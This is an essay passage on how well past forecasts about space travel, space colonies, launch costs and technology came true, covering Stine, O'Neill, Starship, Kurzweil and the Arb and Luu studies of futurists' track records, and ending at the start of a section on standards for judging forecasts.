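Unlike digital minds, space travel has two long-running sets of measurements. The top speed at which people have travelled rose steeply until 1969 and then stopped rising. The cost of putting a kilogram into orbit stayed high for decades and then fell sharply in the 2010s. Enthusiasts have used both trends to predict a future in space.

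### From the horse to Apollo 10

In 1961 G. Harry Stine, a rocket engineer and science fiction writer, described the history of speed as a single curve in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*. The table gives some of his figures up to the 1930s and adds later records.

| Date | Fastest way to travel | Miles per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 BC | Horse | 30 |
| 1905 | Train | 128 |
| Late 1930s | Aeroplane | 500 |
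| 1961 | Spacecraft in orbit | about 17,000 |
| 1969 | Apollo 10, returning from the Moon | 24,791 |
| 2026 | Artemis II, returning from the Moon | 24,664 |

Stine noticed that each kind of vehicle improves quickly and then levels off, and that a new kind had always come along to raise the speed record. The combined curve bent upwards even on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth is a straight line. It was therefore superexponential and, like von Foerster's population curve, ended in a finite-time singularity. Stine concluded that "manned vehicles will be able to achieve near-infinite speeds by 1982", and thought this might happen even sooner.

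He had some reason to trust the curve. By his account, US Air Force officers used it in 1953 to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957, when Sputnik did. Experts who relied on their own judgment could predict dates that were much too late. Soon after Sputnik, the planetarium director I. M. Levitt forecast a crewed trip to the Moon for about 2000.

But Stine admitted he had no idea how anyone would reach near-infinite speed. He inferred from the curve that a breakthrough must be coming, but none came. According to collectSPACE's *Artemis II crew flew fast, earned patch* (2026), the Apollo 10 crew still hold the speed record they set on 26 May 1969. The four Artemis II astronauts, who flew around the Moon in April 2026, travelled farther from Earth than anyone before them but missed the speed record by about half a percent.

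A forecast of ordinary exponential growth would have been bad too. Between the train of 1905 and Apollo 10, people's top speed doubled about every eight and a half years. If it had kept doubling at that rate, people could now travel at 2.7 million miles per hour and reach Mars, at its nearest, in about 13 hours.

The writer Damien Broderick objected in a 1997 mailing-list post titled *STINE* that the curve joins "four or five quite disparate historical trajectories". The progress of trains and aeroplanes was no evidence that engineers would find something faster than a rocket. Each doubling of speed also takes four times as much energy. There was little reason for crews to go faster, because none has been sent beyond the Moon, and a capsule falling back from there reaches about 25,000 miles per hour anyway. NASA's uncrewed Parker Solar Probe has gone much faster, reaching about 430,000 miles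 per hour in 2024 as it fell towards the Sun. So the speed record for human travel stalled partly because of where governments chose to send people.

Stine changed his approach. Centauri Dreams' *A Program for Star Flight* (2013) describes a 1973 article in which he planned a journey to the stars using "what we know now" and ruled out faster-than-light travel.

### A colony by 1988

In *The Colonization of Space*, the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill (1974) relied on engineering calculations rather than a trend curve. He began them in 1969, almost as a joke, as an exercise for first-year students. He proposed giant cylinders that would spin to imitate Earth's gravity, with farmland, streams and natural sunlight inside. They would orbit at L5, a point as far from Earth as the Moon is, where an object tends to stay in place.

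O'Neill planned to save money mainly by getting 98 percent of the first colony's mass from the Moon. Moving a kilogram from the Moon to L5 takes less than 5 percent of the energy needed to lift it from Earth, and an electric track on the Moon's surface could launch the material into space without rockets. Each colony would then help build the next.

| Colony | Length | Population | Earliest date |
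|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 km | 10,000 | 1988 |
| Second | 3.2 km | 100,000 to 200,000 | 1996 |
| Third | 10 km | 200,000 to 2 million | 2002 |
| Fourth | 32 km | 200,000 to 20 million | 2008 |

He estimated that the first colony would cost $30.7 billion in 1972 dollars, slightly less than the Apollo programme. The estimate assumed that rockets based on the Space Shuttle's engines could deliver cargo to L5 for $425 a pound, or about $7,400 a kilogram in today's money. In *Space Colonization and Energy Supply to Earth*, his July 1975 testimony to a committee of Congress, he said the cost might be nearer $100 billion, give or take $50 billion. The colonists would repay it by building satellites to collect sunlight and beam the power to Earth. By 1995, he said, these could meet all American demand for new power stations.

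The dates were the earliest possible ones and depended on a programme that no government began, so the lack of a colony at L5 doesn't refute them. The assumptions about launches could be tested, and they proved wrong. The Space Review's *Revisiting Island One* compares the figures in O'Neill's later book with what happened. Planners had expected each Shuttle to fly 25 to 60 times a year, but each flew about three times a year. Reaching low orbit cost around $10,000 a pound, nearly 25 times what O'Neill had assumed. At that price, the first colony would have cost at least $1 trillion. It would also have needed about 500 flights a year for six years, whereas the Shuttles made 135 flights in thirty years.

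The plan might have failed even with cheaper rockets. Reflective Disequilibrium (2020), a blog that reviewed O'Neill's book, points out that sunlight is only two or three times as plentiful in space as on the ground, and that money spent on improving solar cells would have done far more to make solar power cheap. Solar cells did become cheap, which left the planned colonies with no obvious product to sell.

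### What a kilogram costs

Launch costs have since fallen a long way, but published figures often mix what a launch costs the operator, what a customer pays, and what a company hopes to achieve. In a 2018 paper, Harry Jones, a NASA engineer, put the Shuttle at $54,500 a kilogram and SpaceX's Falcon 9 at about $2,700. That is a twentyfold drop, but it compares the Shuttle's full cost to the government with Falcon 9's advertised price. The Shuttle was also unusually expensive. The drop is about sevenfold when measured from Jones's average for launches between 1970 and 2000, which was $18,500 a kilogram.

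| Rocket | What the figure measures | Dollars per kilogram to low orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle | Full cost to the government | 54,500 |
| Falcon 9, 2018 | Price ($62 million for 22.8 tonnes) | 2,700 |
| Falcon 9, 2026 | Price ($74 million for 17.5 tonnes) | 4,200 |
| Falcon 9, 2026 | Estimated cost to SpaceX (under $28 million for 17.5 tonnes) | under 1,600 |
| Starship | Target (1 percent of the earlier average) | 185 |

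The two Falcon 9 prices assume different loads, because the rocket can carry more if SpaceX doesn't save fuel to land the booster, its first stage. The price of a launch has risen roughly in line with inflation since 2018. Over the same period, SpaceX has flown one booster more than 34 times, and the newsletter LongYield estimates that a launch with a well-used booster costs the company less than $28 million. That estimate isn't audited, but if it is roughly right, SpaceX has kept most of the savings. It can do so because it has few rivals. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company carries out five of every six American launches. So for customers, the price has so far fallen sharply once and then stayed roughly flat after inflation.

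By O'Neill's rule of thumb, delivering cargo to L5 costs four times as much as delivering it to low orbit. That makes Falcon 9's price to L5 about $17,000 a kilogram. SpaceX's own cost would be perhaps $6,400, a little below the $7,400 that O'Neill assumed fifty years ago. Nobody is building his colony, even though launch may now cost no more than he budgeted.

Any further drop in the cost of reaching orbit depends on Starship, which is designed to lift 100 tonnes and return both stages for reuse. *The SpaceX IPO filing has arrived* (2026) reports that SpaceX told investors Starship is critical to cutting that cost by 99 percent or more. New Space Economy cautions that Musk's figures for Starship are SpaceX's own costs, not confirmed prices, and that they remain unproven until the company repeatedly reuses the whole rocket.

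Suppose a Starship costs $100 million to build and carries 100 tonnes. If it flies once, construction alone costs $1,000 per kilogram. If it flies fifty times and each flight takes $10 million in fuel, staff and repairs, the total is $120 per kilogram. At that stage repairs matter more than construction. The Shuttle orbiter was reusable too, but it needed so much work between flights that reuse saved little.

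### Starship and the Moon in November 2026

Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, on its fourteenth test flight, according to The Vanguard USA's *SpaceX Targets Nov. 13 for Starship Flight 15 Double Catch* (2026). On the next flight, SpaceX hoped to catch both stages with the launch tower's arms, which would have been the first full recovery of an orbital rocket. Punto Informatico's *Starship Flight 15* (2026) reports that controllers diverted the booster to the Gulf of Mexico, where it was destroyed, while the upper stage reached orbit and released 26 satellites. The first attempt to catch an upper stage was still some hours away when the Russian site Naked Science (2026) described the flight.

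SpaceX depends heavily on Starship's success. It has spent more than $15 billion on the rocket, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship* (2026). Naked Science reports that the company has stopped taking orders for Falcon 9 launches after 2028. Starship delays come first among the risks listed for investors, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026). Bloomberg's *SpaceX’s Money-Losing Rockets Are Biggest Asset in AI Dream* (2026) reports that the existing launch business took in about $4.1 billion in 2025 but lost money. SpaceX spent $3 billion developing Starship that year.

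NASA plans to land astronauts near the Moon's south pole in 2028, using a version of Starship as the lander. NextLiftoff's *Starship launch schedule* (2026) lists a test of that lander in Earth orbit for June 2027 at the earliest. Nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972, so a landing in 2028 would restore an ability people last had 56 years earlier. Mars is further off because Musk has put the Moon first.

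### Living there

The biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith were enthusiasts for space settlement when they began their book *A City on Mars* (2023), but became sceptics while writing it. They accept that rockets are getting better, but argue that getting to Mars is easier than living there.

Their most basic doubt is about children. A settlement has to replace its people, and nobody knows whether a woman could safely carry a child on Mars, where gravity is 38 percent of Earth's, or whether the child would grow up healthy. Astronauts in orbit lose about 1 percent of the bone in their hips each month. Mars might be less harmful, but the only people who have lived in partial gravity are the twelve who walked on the Moon, none for much more than three days. Researchers could breed mice and then monkeys in a rotating laboratory, but this would take decades, and the first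 human pregnancies would still be experiments on children who couldn't consent.

Radiation is better understood. Mars has a thin atmosphere and no global magnetic field, and NASA's Curiosity rover measured a daily dose there about a hundred times the natural background on Earth. A few metres of soil would block most of it, so settlers could live underground. They would also have to recycle their air and water and grow their own food. The best-known attempt at this is Biosphere 2, a sealed three-acre complex in Arizona where eight people lived from 1991 to 1993. They went hungry, and the oxygen fell so low that their support team had to pump more in. The Weinersmiths want much more research of this kind before anyone tries to live in a sealed settlement months away from help.

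The Weinersmiths also think settlement could make war more likely. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids any country to claim territory beyond Earth but is vague about who may use what, and the best sites on the Moon are few. Two nuclear powers could end up in a dispute over the same crater. They also reject the idea that a city on Mars would soon protect humanity from extinction. Even after a nuclear war, Earth would have air, water and normal gravity, so a shelter here would be far easier to keep going than a city on Mars.

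The physicist Tom Murphy goes further and calls human futures in space a fantasy. In November 2025 he published an exchange with an unnamed astrophysicist on his blog, Do the Math. Murphy accuses enthusiasts of extrapolating from "an anomalous period", mistaking a short burst of growth and invention for the normal course of history. He guesses that engineers have demonstrated perhaps 0.1 percent of what living off Earth would require. He would be more convinced if a colony supported itself for decades on Mount Everest or ten metres under the sea, either of which would be vastly easier than doing so in space.

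The astrophysicist replies that anything the laws of nature allow will happen eventually. Murphy offers digital photographs as a counterexample. A modest image has 3 million pixels, each of which can take almost 17 million colours, so there are 10 to the power of 21.7 million possible images. Physics permits every one of them, but the universe won't last long enough to produce more than a tiny fraction.

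This refutes the claim that everything possible must happen. It is weaker evidence about settlement, because people don't pick projects at random from everything physics allows, and some have been trying to reach Mars for decades. The Everest test is more useful, but nobody has tried to farm the summit because nobody wants to live there, so the lack of a colony could reflect a lack of interest as much as a lack of ability. The speed record does fit Murphy's criticism. It rose steeply for about 140 years, from the first railways to Apollo 10, and anyone who expected that rise to continue would have been wrong about the next 57 years.

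In *[To] the last [be] human*, Brad Tabas attacks the moral case for expanding into space. MacAskill and others argue that a civilisation spread across many stars could contain vastly more people and last far longer. Tabas thinks this reasoning leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. He also quotes the geneticist Christopher Mason, who thinks people may need protections engineered into their bodies even to survive a trip to Mars. Tabas doubts that we should want a future that requires settlers to give up their bodies, and perhaps their minds.

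Tabas overstates his opponents' position when he says their argument would hold even if everyone in the future lived the worst life imaginable. Parfit's conclusion concerns lives that are just worth living, and a philosopher who adds up well-being would count lives worse than that as a loss. Tabas also leaves open whether there are better reasons to settle space. He quotes one from Toby Ord, who notes that humanity could survive indefinitely if it lived in a growing number of places and a disaster in one didn't affect the others. That requires settlements that can live without supplies from Earth, and disasters that stay in one place, as an asteroid impact would but a hostile AI might not.

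### Galaxies for six hours of sunlight

The boldest case for expansion relies on machines rather than human bodies. In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), the philosopher Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculate what it would take to send machines to every galaxy within reach. They wanted to show that the lack of any sign of other civilisations is even more puzzling than people had thought.

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan begins on Mercury, which is close to the Sun and rich in metal. Robots mine the surface, build solar collectors and put them into orbit around the Sun. The collectors power more mining, which supplies material for more collectors. Each round speeds up the next, and they calculate that the robots could take the whole planet apart in about 31 years. The finished swarm would capture much of the Sun's output and use it to launch probes toward other galaxies. Each probe would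 coast for millions or billions of years, slow down with a small rocket, land on a suitable rock and build copies of itself.

Probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach about 116 million galaxies, and the Sun gives out enough energy to launch them. A kilogram moving at that speed carries about 1.4 × 10^16 joules, as much as a three-megaton bomb, but the Sun gives out 3.8 × 10^26 joules every second. Launching two probes to each galaxy, each weighing a tonne including its braking fuel, would take about 3.2 × 10^27 joules, or less than nine seconds of the Sun's output. Faster probes could reach billions of galaxies but would need far more energy and braking fuel. The six hours in the title of "Eternity in Six Hours" is roughly how long the Sun would take to supply the energy for a launch on this scale.

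The energy required is small only for a civilisation that already has the swarm, since one second of the Sun's output is about 600,000 times as much energy as humanity now uses in a year. The plan also assumes robots that can run an industry without people, a probe that can copy itself from raw rock, launchers far beyond any that exist, and machinery that still works after millions of years in space. Armstrong and Sandberg support the assumption of a self-copying probe by pointing to living things, since an acorn contains everything needed to make an oak and then more acorns. This is an argument about feasibility. The 31 years start when someone has the robots, and the paper doesn't show when that will be.

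### Cost, biology and motive

Enough money would remove some obstacles to settlement. SpaceX expects a city on Mars to need millions of tonnes of cargo. Suppose landing each tonne there requires launching six tonnes into low orbit, most of it fuel. At Falcon 9's present price, launching a million tonnes of cargo would cost about $25 trillion, nearly a quarter of the world's annual output. At $185 a kilogram, it would cost $1.1 trillion, which several rich countries could pay for over a few decades. So if Starship meets its target, launch costs will no longer be a good reason to expect that nobody will settle Mars.

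| Obstacle | Human settlers | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Cost, which may fall a great deal | Cost, with less to carry |
| Radiation | Mostly cost, since soil blocks it | Cost of shielding and spare parts |
| Low gravity | Biology, with effects over a lifetime unknown | Little effect |
| Children | Biology, never tested | Factories, never tested |
| Food and air | Biology, with no lasting success so far | Not needed |
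| Making complex parts locally | Never done | Never done, and essential |
| A reason to stay | Weak so far | Depends on who sends them |

Money can solve some of the biological problems of settling space. O'Neill's cylinders would spin partly to give the people inside normal gravity, and their soil and air would block cosmic rays. Settlers would avoid two of the main dangers of Mars, but they would have to build their own land. Spending more can't quickly show whether children raised off Earth would be healthy at sixty. If the first were born in 2045, doctors wouldn't know until about 2105.

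Motive is harder to predict than either. The United States went to the Moon to beat the Soviet Union, and stopped going once it had won. The writer J. N. Nielsen argues in a Centauri Dreams essay that different kinds of society will build different things in space, much as Japan built railways and the Americas built roads. Rivalry with China might lead the United States to fund a base, or a religious movement or a few very rich enthusiasts might fund one. But none of them would necessarily keep paying for the generations a base would need to become self-sufficient, and nobody has yet found anything settlers could sell to Earth for enough to support themselves.

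Machines avoid most of the biological problems of living in space, and they have already travelled much farther than people, with rovers on Mars and probes beyond the planets. AI that could design and run factories would make self-sustaining industry on the Moon or Mars much more plausible, though some parts, such as computer chips, depend on thousands of suppliers on Earth. A town of digital people might be a community and so count as space settlement, unlike a mine run by robots. Capable machines would also weaken the economic case for sending humans, since a company that wanted metal or computing power in space would have no reason to pay for air and food. Most of the people who went would go because they wanted to live there, and they or their supporters would have to pay for it.

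## How earlier forecasts turned out

Stine's speed curve and O'Neill's first colony are easy to remember because they failed so badly, but picking out failures doesn't show how often forecasters are right. Neither does picking out successes, such as the telephone screens for reading documents that Isaac Asimov described in 1964. A fair test requires choosing the forecasters before checking how their predictions turned out. Two studies of this kind appeared in 2022 and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

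### Three science fiction writers

The economist Tyler Cowen put a common objection to Karnofsky's forecasts about AI as a question: how good were past thinkers at predicting the future, if we don't just select those who are famous for being right? Karnofsky asked the consultancy Arb Research to find out. He explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he picked Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction. They had thought a good deal about technology, but readers valued them for their stories rather than for the accuracy of their forecasts.

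Arb looked for predictions only in the writers' non-fiction. It collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the total, and searched them with software and by eye. Arb and its contractors marked each prediction as unambiguously right, unambiguously wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something people already knew, to 5, for a prescient claim with no trend behind it. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb generally gave them the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions.

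The table shows Karnofsky's results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. His percentages leave out ambiguous cases and near misses. "Difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right | Share right, difficult predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44 percent | 48 percent (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47 percent | 58 percent (14 of 24) |
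| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32 percent | 6 percent (1 of 17) |

In the text, Karnofsky rounds these figures up slightly, to about half for Asimov and Clarke and "closer to 35%" for Heinlein. Asimov impressed him most. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning a crewed expedition. But he also thought ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983. Many of Heinlein's correct predictions were obvious, such as his prediction that there would be no time travel.

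Karnofsky calls the record "fine", and would accept "mediocre" but not "hopeless". He admits there is no agreed standard for how many predictions a good forecaster should get right, so he read the predictions and judged how hard they looked. He thinks the three writers were mostly guessing, whereas researchers have spent thousands of hours on forecasts of transformative AI. Even if those forecasts were only as good as Asimov's, he argues, a roughly one-in-two chance of being right would be enough to take them seriously.

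But the success rate for a mixed set of predictions isn't the probability that the boldest one will come true. Asimov's 44 percent covers claims about telephones, contraception and space probes, and few of them would have changed the world as much as AI that does most human work. Karnofsky's strictest category is a closer comparison, since it includes only difficult predictions about technology that gave a definite date. In that category, Asimov got five of six right, Clarke got six of eleven, and Heinlein got his only one wrong. That is a good record, but it covers just eighteen predictions.

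### A stricter examiner

The programmer and blogger Dan Luu began with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing people for their successes or failures. He graded each prediction as written and counted a near miss as a miss. He left out statements too vague to grade, including any that said only that something "may" happen.

| Futurist | Share right | What Luu thinks they relied on |
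|---|---|---|
| Patrick Dixon | 10 percent | Continuing existing trends |
| Ray Kurzweil | 7 percent | Exponential progress in almost everything |
| Michio Kaku | 3 percent | Quantum physics, computers and biotechnology as cures for most problems |
| Gerard O'Neill | About 0, from few predictions | Backing whatever earlier futurists had underrated |
| Buckminster Fuller | 0, from few predictions | Loose associations between words |
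| Alvin Toffler | Mostly too vague to score | Continuing exponential trends |
| John Naisbitt | Too vague to score | Counting topics in newspapers |

For comparison, Luu then had to choose some accurate forecasters from memory, which he admits could bias the results. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50 percent on nine predictions he made in 2004, mostly about the next five to ten years. Microsoft's leaders rarely gave dates in their internal memos of the 1990s, so Luu couldn't score their predictions, but they saw early that the web browser would become a more important platform than any operating system. Yegge and the Microsoft executives knew their subjects in detail and criticised their own past mistakes. The futurists on Wikipedia's list, by contrast, tended to apply one or two big ideas to everything, and to publicise their correct predictions and forget the wrong ones.

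Kurzweil's forecast of life expectancy illustrates Luu's point. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that progress was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year and would be adding more than a year within a decade. At that rate, people's remaining life expectancy would stop shrinking as they aged. According to Luu, the actual gain was about 0.3 years a year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and it wasn't speeding up. Much of the worldwide gain came from preventing early deaths, which is little evidence of how long the healthiest people can live. Toffler made a similar mistake in 1970 when he listed growth in population, the economy and the speed of travel as trends on which to base forecasts, several of which were about to slow.

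Even a correctly predicted trend can lead to a wrong forecast. Dixon was roughly right in 1998 about how fast phone lines would get cheaper, but he wrongly inferred that people would have many of them at home by 2005. People bought mobile phones instead, which he had also expected to spread quickly.

Luu's best performer is the economist Bryan Caplan, who reported winning all 23 of his public bets. Caplan mostly waits for someone to make a rash claim and bets against it. This method wins bets, but Luu points out that it will never predict a big change until the change is already very likely. Forecasts of steady growth have the same weakness, and one made in 1700 would have missed the industrial revolution.

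Luu's comparison isn't quite fair to the futurists, because Yegge and the Microsoft executives mostly looked a few years ahead in their own field, while Kaku was writing in 1997 about everything from computers to medicine in 2020. Luu replies that the futurists' short-range predictions were far less than 50 percent accurate too. He also thinks some questions can be forecast further ahead than the three to five years that Tetlock's research suggests. In 1980 someone could reasonably have guessed that computers would keep getting smaller and faster, but an event like the Arab Spring depended on a series of coincidences that nobody could have foreseen.

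### How much the rules decide

Luu criticizes both Arb's study and Karnofsky's use of it. Luu argues that leaving out near misses raises the success rate, because they are still misses. Arb also marked as right some passages that Luu wouldn't call predictions, such as a series of questions about what computers might do to professional sport. Other passages say that something "may well" happen, or that a known problem will become more apparent. Luu also objects that Karnofsky compares the success rate for these loose statements with that of precise modern forecasts, which are much easier to get wrong.

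Arb grouped near misses with ambiguous cases, so separating them requires going back to the individual predictions. But we can calculate the largest effect the group could have.

| Writer | If the whole group counts as wrong | If it is left out | If the whole group counts as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 35 percent | 44 percent | 56 percent |
| Clarke | 40 percent | 47 percent | 54 percent |
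| Heinlein | 28 percent | 32 percent | 39 percent |

So this rule could explain about nine points of Asimov's score, but not the whole gap between him and Kurzweil. Luu agrees that the three writers would still do significantly better than the futurists he assessed. The rest must come from what the judges accepted as a prediction, or from the writers being better forecasters.

A sentence Heinlein wrote in 1949 shows how hard it can be to judge a forecast. He said that we would have space travel "not fifty years from now, but much sooner." The Soviet Union launched Sputnik eight years later, and Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961. Arb still marked the prediction wrong, and when a reader objected, one of its researchers quoted the lines that lead up to it. In them, a husband tells his wife that when she is as old and frail as Aunt Jane, she too will go to live on the Moon. Heinlein was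 therefore predicting space travel for ordinary people, which hasn't happened.

Luu didn't grade Heinlein, but we can apply his rules to the same sentence.

| How a judge reads the sentence | Effect on Karnofsky's percentage | Under Luu's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Some people will travel in space | Right | Right |
| Ordinary people will travel in space | Wrong | Wrong |
| Ordinary people will, and a few astronauts come close to that | Left out as a near miss | Wrong |
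| Too vague to tell | Left out | Left out |

Strict grading can help the forecaster. A grader who takes the sentence literally and ignores Aunt Jane has to mark it right, while one who reads the whole passage generously, for what Heinlein meant, has to mark it wrong. Heinlein also predicted that a continent-wide radar network with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb first marked this as right, apparently because planes have autopilots, and changed it to ambiguous when the same reader complained. The reader would have marked it wrong. Arb had offered readers $5 for every entry they got it to change, so they have probably found other mistakes of this kind too.

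Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* describes a small later test of whether someone else could repeat Arb's scoring. Spicer gave language models one of Asimov's newspaper articles and asked them to find and score the predictions, using broadly the same rules. In a typical run the model found 15 predictions, and Arb had found 14. Ten matched, and the model gave seven of those the same score as Arb. The model's scores were generally harsher at first, so Spicer adjusted the instructions several times to bring them closer to Arb's, which makes the agreement weaker evidence than a fresh comparison would be. The test also covered only one article, and one of the models found between 6 and 17 predictions in it, depending on the run.

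### Kurzweil's own score and other people's

Kurzweil, an inventor of reading machines for the blind, described life in 2009, 2019 and later decades in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Several groups have graded his predictions, and his own assessment is by far the most favourable.

| Who graded | Predictions | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94 percent "entirely" or "essentially" correct |
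| Kurzweil, a wider count | 147 | 86 percent |
| Nine volunteers, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | 42 percent true or weakly true |
| A second group of volunteers, 2013 | The same 172 | 30 percent true or weakly true |
| 34 volunteers, 2020 | 105 for 2019 | 24 percent true or weakly true |
| Luu, 2022 | 59 from a list on Wikipedia | 7 percent |

Stuart Armstrong, who also co-wrote the plan for sending machines to other galaxies, organised both volunteer projects. For the first, described in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he asked volunteers to grade each prediction on a five-point scale from true to false. He judged Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment". The predictions for 2019 did worse. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 12 percent of the grades were true, 12 percent weakly true and 52 percent false. Many of the failures concerned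 virtual reality, which Kurzweil expected to be so convincing that people could be fooled about whether someone was in the room.

Luu thinks even 12 percent is too high. The figure is a share of all the grades, and volunteers could skip predictions, so predictions that more people graded count for more. When he averaged the grades for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 had an average closest to "true". But a few people who disagree can shift an average a lot. If eight volunteers grade a prediction 1, for true, and two grade it 5, for false, the average is 1.8, which rounds to "weakly true". Another reader removed the volunteers who had skipped many predictions and found the most common grade for each prediction instead. It was "true" for 14 of the 105, or 13 percent, so the original figure is more accurate than Luu suggests.

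In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, the science journalist John Rennie attributes Kurzweil's figure of 94 percent to loose wording. In 2005 Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010, becoming so small that people would wear them in their clothes and see images written directly onto the retina. Rennie thinks a defender could count smartphones and tablets as fulfilling this prediction, though many people already carried smartphones in 2005, so on that reading it had come true before Kurzweil made it. When a blogger questioned his claim that computer displays built into eyeglasses would be in use by 2009, Kurzweil answered that some existed and that he had never said they would be common.

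### What a success rate leaves out

A forecaster's hit rate shows foresight only if it beats what informed people expected at the time, and none of these studies has a reliable figure for that. Getting five predictions out of ten right is no better than a coin toss if informed people considered each an even bet, but it shows remarkable foresight if they gave each a one-in-ten chance. Armstrong thought that even 30 percent correct was much better than chance for predictions as specific as Kurzweil's, but when a reader asked how he would calculate the chance rate, he said it was only a subjective impression.

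Rennie notes that admirers praise Kurzweil for predicting in 1990 that people would use portable computers to reach networks of libraries and information services. But by 1987 the French were already using nearly three million home terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. Luu found that Kurzweil's few successes tended to be safe predictions, such as that the economy wouldn't collapse. Luu doesn't think anyone should get credit for boldness when all their bold predictions fail.

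Arb tried to deal with this problem by using difficulty ratings, but these depend on people in 2022 guessing what seemed obvious in 1964. Hindsight can also make a good forecast look silly. Gavin Leech, who worked on the study, often smirked at a claim and then realised it had come true under another name.

The choice of forecasters may also bias the results. Karnofsky tried to avoid picking people for their accuracy, but a writer whose imagined future soon looked ridiculous may have been less likely to join the Big Three. Futurists can become famous by making many predictions, since someone who makes 500 and gets 4 percent right still has 20 successes to advertise. The predictions also aren't independent, because a single belief about virtual reality or computer chips can make a dozen of them right or wrong together.

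In *Futurism's Track Record*, Luke Muehlhauser, who has reviewed the evidence on long-range forecasting for Open Philanthropy, says he thinks futurists have been fairly good at predicting what would be technically possible, and much better at it than educated people of their time. But they were often too optimistic about dates, and like everyone else they had little success predicting social effects or which inventions people would buy. These are his impressions from reading old predictions, and he says a systematic survey would be better.

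The other studies show the same pattern. Scientific American concluded from Asimov's list for 2014 that almost every new technology takes longer to arrive than science fiction writers imagine, and that some of his hopes failed for lack of will. Engineers could have built his large desert solar stations earlier, but political and economic obstacles delayed them. Dixon understood the price of phone lines better than how people would use them. The 1960 forecast of infinite population failed because families changed their behaviour.

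Claims about feasibility do well, though, because a futurist can always say that something nobody has built yet needs more time. A forecast with a date can fail once that date passes.

Pessimists have done no better. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. When they didn't, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s". About 45 percent of the forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's book about the year 2000 were right, according to a 2002 paper that Karnofsky cites. Muehlhauser interprets them as having been 90 to 95 percent confident. Karnofsky takes this as evidence that forecasters can be badly overconfident and still say something useful.

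### AI forecasts that have come due

Forecasts of AI have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic since the field began. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five well-known cases, including the Dartmouth conference of 1956 and the criticisms of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. The Dartmouth organisers hoped that ten scientists could make a significant advance towards thinking machines in one summer. Dreyfus doubted that the whole approach could succeed, and Muehlhauser thinks informed opinion has been moving away from his view for decades.

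Recent forecasters have been more explicit about their uncertainty. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra used the human brain and its evolution as guides to estimate how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI, and when developers could afford it. Karnofsky summarised her result as a more than 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50 percent by 2055 and about 80 percent by 2100.

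Luu objects that these probabilities depend heavily on how cheap computing becomes after 2025, and that Cotra, who isn't a specialist in computer hardware, had little basis for estimating that. Her model gives a 34 percent chance of transformative AI if hardware stops improving and an 88 percent chance if computing is free and unlimited. Hardly anyone expects either extreme, so hardware alone creates less uncertainty than that range suggests. Luu's more serious objection is that a detailed model can make a guess look like a measurement. He would trust a plain guess of 80 percent at least as much, because it would be clear where the number came from.

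It is too early to judge Cotra's forecast, because none of her dates has arrived. In 2022 she moved her own median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. AI had progressed faster over the previous two years than she expected, but the new date could still prove less accurate than the old one.

Forecasts of test results can be checked much sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how accurately people predict, asks panels of experts about AI. Their median forecast for one coding benchmark, a standard set of programming problems, was a score of 14 percent, but a model scored 33 percent. *AI 2027*, in contrast, overestimated the pace of progress, according to a later self-assessment. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected dates for general AI have also moved later.

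Experts have not always underestimated AI, and enthusiasts have not always exaggerated it. Some forecasts are also easier to check than others. Anyone can compare a benchmark score with the forecast, but a predicted date for general AI can change because people have changed their minds about what counts as general.

Luu's findings suggest giving extra weight to people who know the technology from the inside. He recalls that in 2012 quite a few people at Google already wanted the company to bet heavily on deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. But well-informed people can still forecast badly. Steve Ballmer was running Microsoft when he said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market. Insiders at AI companies also have a commercial reason to encourage high expectations, which makes their forecasts harder to interpret than Yegge's notes about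 programming languages.

Even a perfect forecast of benchmark scores would not settle the economic dispute, as the gap between AI's coding ability and software releases shows. Someone who knew in 2020 exactly how well AI would write programs in 2026 could still have made Dixon's mistake about phone lines and expected people to use far more software than they do.

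## Standards for telling extrapolation from speculation

It took decades to find out how accurate Asimov's and Kurzweil's forecasts were. Someone deciding now whether to pay for a Moon base or draft a law on digital minds needs standards for judging forecasts before the outcome is known. Philosophers, statisticians and AI researchers have proposed several. Old forecasts can be used to test them, since a good standard should have separated those that came true from those that failed.

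### From "if" to "then"

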